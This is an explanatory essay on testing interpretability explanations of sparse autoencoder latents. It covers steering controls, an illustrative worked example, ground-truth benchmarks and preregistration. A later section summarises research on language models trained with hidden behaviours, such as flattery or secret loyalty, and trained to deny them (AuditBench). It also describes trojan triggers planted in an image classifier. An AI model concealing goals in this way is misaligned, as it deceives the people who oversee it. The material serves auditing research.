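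Hoang and colleagues studied how much a latent's effect varies with context. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns a label to each pair of trigger words, and Gemma-2-2B has to give the right label when a pair appears among other words. They found nine latents in a TopK SAE that were active on nearly all such prompts. Ablating all nine lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random latents with similar activation frequencies and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 such sets. The selected latents therefore mattered as a group, although this doesn't show that each one did. In another SAE, the gap between selected and random latents on a copying task was much smaller (95.7% compared with 98.3%).

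The study then ablated latents one at a time in many contexts and compared the changes to the logits. For latents selected on four tasks of this general kind, the changes had a consistent direction in only 3 of 239 cases. Among latents associated with a city's country, the changes were consistent for 25 of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts. These counts depend on the study's thresholds, and all the results come from one layer of one model.

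A latent can have a simple function even if its effect on the vocabulary varies between prompts. For example, a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Someone who steered it and looked for one particular word would wrongly conclude that it does nothing systematic. The neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts is the opposite case, with varied inputs and one output. An explanation should therefore state separately what activates the latent and how its effect depends on the context.

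### Effects that other changes also produce

A large change to an activation may affect the output regardless of the change's direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions move activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a hidden pathway, as in the patching illusion, or cause changes in behaviour that the original test doesn't reveal.

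The usual control is a random direction of equal length, but one random direction is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events and compared the results with one random direction. At the second-highest steering strength, the random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.58 percentage points. Steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.70 points relative to this control, and steering away lowered it by 17.78. Compared with no steering, the rise is about 17 points and the fall about 24, so the choice of baseline determines which effect looks stronger. Testing many random directions also shows how much their effects vary.

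The same study tested six steering strengths, which gives a dose curve. Steering differed significantly from no steering in both directions only at the two highest strengths. If a feature never exceeds 8 on real text, an effect that grows steadily between 2 and 8 is much better evidence than one that first appears at 80. The researcher should also plot the effect on unrelated tasks against the same strengths. If performance on arithmetic and grammar falls as quickly as the behaviour of interest changes, general damage may explain both.

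*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) went further and matched the controls for this damage. It tested a common method that steers with the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples. One group of control directions had the same length as the real direction, another was computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a third changed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Steering with the real direction increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three control groups stayed near zero, so general damage is unlikely to explain the gain.

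A confounded direction would still pass all these controls. Steering with the "deception" direction from the film-script example could make the model write more like a film script, with deceptive characters, while random and shuffled directions would not have this effect.

A stricter test compares the feature's direction with other meaningful directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* steered two models with a vector for a particular task. In Llama, the normalised effect was 0.824, and four other vectors of the same length gave between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task's vector gave 0.544 and a random one gave 0.175, but three vectors with other structure gave between 0.612 and 0.665. If the random vector had been the only control, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the task. For the deception direction, the corresponding control is a style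 direction of the same length, built from honest film dialogue and honest encyclopaedia text. If it makes the model's answers just as deceptive, the experiment gives no reason to prefer "deception" to "style" as the explanation.

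## Testing one feature explanation from start to finish

Few studies run all of these tests on a single feature, so this example, including its numbers, is invented to show how they fit together. Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 16,384 latents for one layer of a language model. She compares 500 doubtful forum posts with 500 confident encyclopaedia passages, ranks the latents by Cohen's d, and reads the strongest examples for the top 20. One latent has a d of 1.3 and responds to sentences like "maybe it's the battery, but I honestly don't know?", so she labels it "the writer expresses doubt".

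With 500 texts per group, chance alone would produce a largest d of about 0.25, so the latent separates the two sets. But it may be responding to something other than doubt.

### The claim and its rivals

Before looking at new data, the researcher turns the label into two testable claims. The first is that the latent is active when the writer expresses doubt, in whatever words, and mostly inactive otherwise. She will reject this claim if, in any kind of text she tests, the latent is active on fewer than half of the passages that express doubt or on more than 30% of the others. The second claim is that steering with the latent makes the model express more doubt than steering with comparison directions does. Both claims apply only to this layer of this model and to English passages of 30 to 100 words.

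Her two sets of text also differed in at least three other ways. The forum posts used more words like "maybe", had more question marks and were more informal, and the latent could be responding to any of these. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives a useful way to list such differences. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each with a rule that a computer can mark true or false for any text. One such rule is "contains 'maybe', 'perhaps' or 'might'". In the researcher's discovery texts, it correctly predicts whether the latent is active 81% of the time, so she has to take this rival explanation seriously.

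She then collects two more sets of text from other websites and authors. One is for testing, and the other is a reserve that she won't open unless she has to revise the claim.

### The first tests

She first samples 200 activating passages, 20 from each tenth of the activation range. Two people label them without seeing the activations. Doubt appears in 85% of the passages from the top three tenths, 60% from the middle four and 25% from the bottom three. This narrows the claim but doesn't rule out any of the rival explanations. She now counts the latent as active only above the bottom three tenths, where 71% of the passages express doubt. Because she chose this threshold using these 200 passages, she uses different ones for the next test.

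The next test varies doubt and each suspected confounder independently, with 100 passages for each combination. The table gives the share of passages on which the latent is active.

| Suspected confounder | Doubt, with it | Doubt, without it | No doubt, with it | No doubt, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text (compared with newspaper columns) | 68% | 64% | 12% | 9% |
| Question mark | 70% | 66% | 14% | 10% |
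| Hedge word such as "maybe" | 88% | 31% | 24% | 6% |

Forum text and question marks each add only three or four percentage points, so neither can explain the latent. But the last row contradicts the claim, because the latent is active on only 31% of doubtful passages without a hedge word, well below the required half. It is inactive on passages like "I've checked the lock three times and I'm going back to check again."

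The latent is active on only 24% of polite uses of "maybe", such as "Maybe you could open a window". If it detected hedge words, it would be about as active on these as on real doubt, so the word "maybe" is not a good explanation either.

The researcher reads the 31 passages that activated the latent without a hedge word and finds that most contain phrases missing from her list, such as "not sure" and "I can't tell". She therefore narrows the claim to "the writer states uncertainty in explicit words". She wrote this explanation to fit the test results, so the same results can't count as evidence for it.

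### The retest

She now opens the reserve set. Her new prediction is that the latent will be active on at least 75% of passages where the writer states uncertainty explicitly, and on at most 30% of passages with implied doubt, polite hedges or no doubt. She also includes passages that report somebody else's uncertainty ("Anna wasn't sure the train would come"), but makes no prediction about them. There are 200 passages of each kind.

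| Passage | Latent active |
|---|---|
| The writer states uncertainty explicitly | 84% |
| The writer only implies doubt | 17% |
| Polite hedge without doubt | 22% |
| No doubt and no hedge | 5% |
| Somebody else's stated uncertainty | 71% |

The prediction holds, but the last row suggests that the phrase "the writer" is wrong. The label "the text states uncertainty in explicit words" fits all five results. However, she chose this broader wording after seeing them, so it remains exploratory until someone tests it on another set.

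She compares the latent with null models on the first four kinds of passage. The latent correctly classifies 84% of the explicit statements and an average of 85% of the other passages, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. She then generates 99 random dictionaries of 16,384 directions and uses the earlier data to select the best direction from each. These directions score between 0.61 and 0.70 on the reserve set, so chance matches in a large dictionary are unlikely to explain the latent's score. She also trains SAEs on three networks that have random layers but keep the original token embeddings. Their best latents score 0.70 to 0.73, so the embeddings alone don't explain the result.

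A plain list of phrases such as "maybe" and "not sure" is a stronger baseline. It matches 90% of the explicit statements but also 95% of the polite hedges, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The latent does better almost entirely because it usually stays inactive on polite hedges, which suggests that it responds to how the words are used.

Finally, she steers the model on 300 neutral prompts, at a strength within the latent's normal range. The share of continuations that express doubt rises from 12% to 31%. Steering with twenty random directions of the same length gives shares between 10% and 16%, and steering with a direction for forum style gives 15%. These results support the second claim, but when she prevents the model from writing any phrase on her list, steering raises the share only from 6% to 9%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 300 prompts. Steering makes the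 model write phrases of uncertainty, but she has no good evidence that it does more. Ablating the latent where it is active barely changes how often the model expresses doubt, so she has no evidence that the model needs the latent to do so.

The final explanation is less interesting than the original label but much safer to use. Anyone using the original label to monitor a model for doubt would have missed about 83% of the passages that only imply doubt.

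### Checking the procedure against known answers

A procedure like this could reject every explanation, or accept confounded ones. The researcher can easily check hers with artificial activations. She makes one set that follows people's labels for explicit uncertainty and another that follows the word "maybe", and adds the same amount of noise to both. At the sample sizes she plans to use, the procedure should accept the explicit uncertainty explanation for the first set and reject it for the second.

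Testing whether a method can find what a real network uses is harder, because the network may ignore a planted cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, which researchers at MIT and Microsoft presented in 2022, solved this by giving photographs of birds random labels, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. The team then altered every picture in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A model that is more than 95% accurate on such data has to use the alteration. An earlier test by other researchers gave dogs and birds different backgrounds without randomizing the labels, and treated the background as the feature a method should find. The team found that a model could do just as well from the animals alone.

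Seventy of 100 models passed the accuracy threshold. For these models, a good attribution method should place nearly all the importance on the altered area. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, placed 69% there on average. A random map would have placed about 40% there, because the area covered about 40% of the picture. The methods also tended to find a watermark more easily than the absence of one. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, this makes a model's negative predictions harder to trust.

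The same team tested attention weights, which many people read as a measure of how important each word is. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The team recommends a "dry run" of any interpretability method on a model that must use a known feature before applying it to the model of interest.

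*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such tools help people find a planted fault. The researchers trained an image classifier with 12 trojans, which are deliberate associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. One trojan made the classifier more likely to label a picture containing a fork as a cicada. Most of the 16 attribution tools tested struggled to beat a simple edge detector at highlighting triggers, even in pictures that contained them.

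The researchers also tested nine tools that generate images to show what produces a given output. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best tool and 49% with all nine together, which was not a significant improvement. With the best tool, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% identified a trigger based on the texture of jaguar fur. That is far below chance, so the images must have misled people. Real faults are probably harder to find, because trojans tend to be strong associations and people looking for real faults have no list of options.

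### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks extend this idea to language models and SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". It treats each SAE latent as a detector of its closest true feature and calculates F1, which combines precision and recall. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect at least those features.

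The benchmark also shows that explained variance, a standard measure, can mislead. When the researchers made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. A researcher with only real activations would see the improvement but could not detect the worse match. Every true feature in this benchmark is a straight direction, so good results might not carry over to real networks, but an SAE that fails here is unlikely to do better on a real one.

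Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with known internal units on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known directions, and these are the directions an SAE is meant to recover. They gave an SAE the correct numbers of total and active latents. The cosine between each true direction and the closest SAE direction averaged only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. By a rough calculation, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the correct dictionary.

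This test has known correct answers for the directions but not for their labels. To show that the neurons have clear meanings, Korznikov and colleagues used automated explanations of 100 neurons, which scored 0.866 in a detection test, and inspected another 20 neurons by hand. The automated explanations could be confounded in the same way as "the writer expresses doubt".

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help find hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. Another AI model then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has the tested version continue many varied pieces of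 raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little, and steering with an "honesty" direction lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

SAEs could have done poorly even if their labels were correct. The tool used activations from 50 generic prompts, and a latent for a rare behaviour might not be active on any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigating model didn't use or failed to turn into a good guess. So a correct explanation of a latent may still be of little practical help.

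### Preregistration

The researcher in the example wrote her predictions down first, but readers can't verify this. Preregistration solves this problem by recording the predictions, thresholds and analysis somewhere public before the data exist or anyone has looked at them. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) did this in a version-control system and added later changes as dated amendments. It lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. The researchers also registered results that would refute their hypotheses. Of the seven that applied, two occurred.

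Some analyses can be exploratory, as long as readers can tell which ones were preregistered. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a table marking each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or post hoc with a rule written before the result was known. One of its preregistered predictions required a gain of 8.25 percentage points. The actual gain was 6.4, which the paper reports as "unclear". In the example, the result for other people's uncertainty would be marked exploratory.

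*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap, quick experiments need preregistration because it is so easy to try many versions of them. This answers researchers who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument also applies to feature tests. With ten independent tries, a useless feature has a 40% chance of passing a test at the 5% level at least once. In response to the worry that preregistration favours yes-or-no tests, the paper notes that a plan can also specify an effect size to estimate.

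Preregistration doesn't guarantee a good test. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its analysis in advance, found the opposite of what it had predicted about the geometry of SAE features, and argues that this discipline makes the result trustworthy. Preregistration does make it unlikely that the researchers chose the analysis to suit the result, but it wouldn't remove a confounder from the planned comparison.

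A preregistered test can also be too weak. Chen fixed a rule in advance for deciding whether the position of the strongest activation distorts the ranking of features, and the test showed no distortion. Chen then planted a position cue in half of 43 features and repeated the test 200 times, and the rule never detected the cue. As Chen acknowledges, the original result is very weak evidence that position does not distort the rankings. Running the check with planted cues first would have revealed the problem.

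### What a paper should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist of what to report with automated explanation scores: the corpus, the sampling method, the number of independent draws, the name and version of the explaining model, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist is easy to follow, but it omits the scoring model, which they acknowledge can also affect results. A paper could also report every item even if its explanation is confounded.

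*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for more. Researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered, how much the best one fails to explain, how uncertain it is, how null models scored, and which alternatives remain. This covers the claim as well as the score, but it leaves more to the researcher's judgement. Neither list explicitly asks how many features the researchers examined before choosing one, although readers need this to judge the risk of a selection effect. A combined list for a feature explanation could be:

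- the exact claim, including whether it concerns what activates the feature or what the feature does, and the model, layer and kinds of text it applies to
- how many features the researchers scored, read and tested, and how they chose the one they report (in the example, 16,384, 20 and 1)
- which data they used to find the feature, write the explanation and test it, and every revision they made along the way
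- the corpus, how common the concept is in it, the activation threshold, and the models that wrote and scored explanations
- the result for each rival explanation, including failed tests, with its uncertainty
- the scores of the null models, simple rules and intervention controls
- the rivals that nobody has tested

### Cost, and when less is enough

The text tests in the example use 2,400 passages. If two people label every passage and each label takes 15 seconds, the labeling takes 20 hours of work in total. Testing all 16,384 latents this way would take about 328,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work, so researchers can test only a few features by hand.

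Running the quickest tests first can save work. Checking a list of simple rules against stored activations takes minutes and may be enough to reject the explanation. The null models that require training new SAEs can wait until the explanation has passed every other test.

Someone who is only looking for ideas can stop after reading 20 latents, as long as she presents the label as a hypothesis and says how many latents she read. If the label will support a published claim about what a model represents, it needs the tests on held-out and crossed texts. A claim about what the feature does also needs interventions with controls. If people will rely on the feature to monitor a model, they should test it on the kind of text the monitor will encounter, and again when the model or the text changes.
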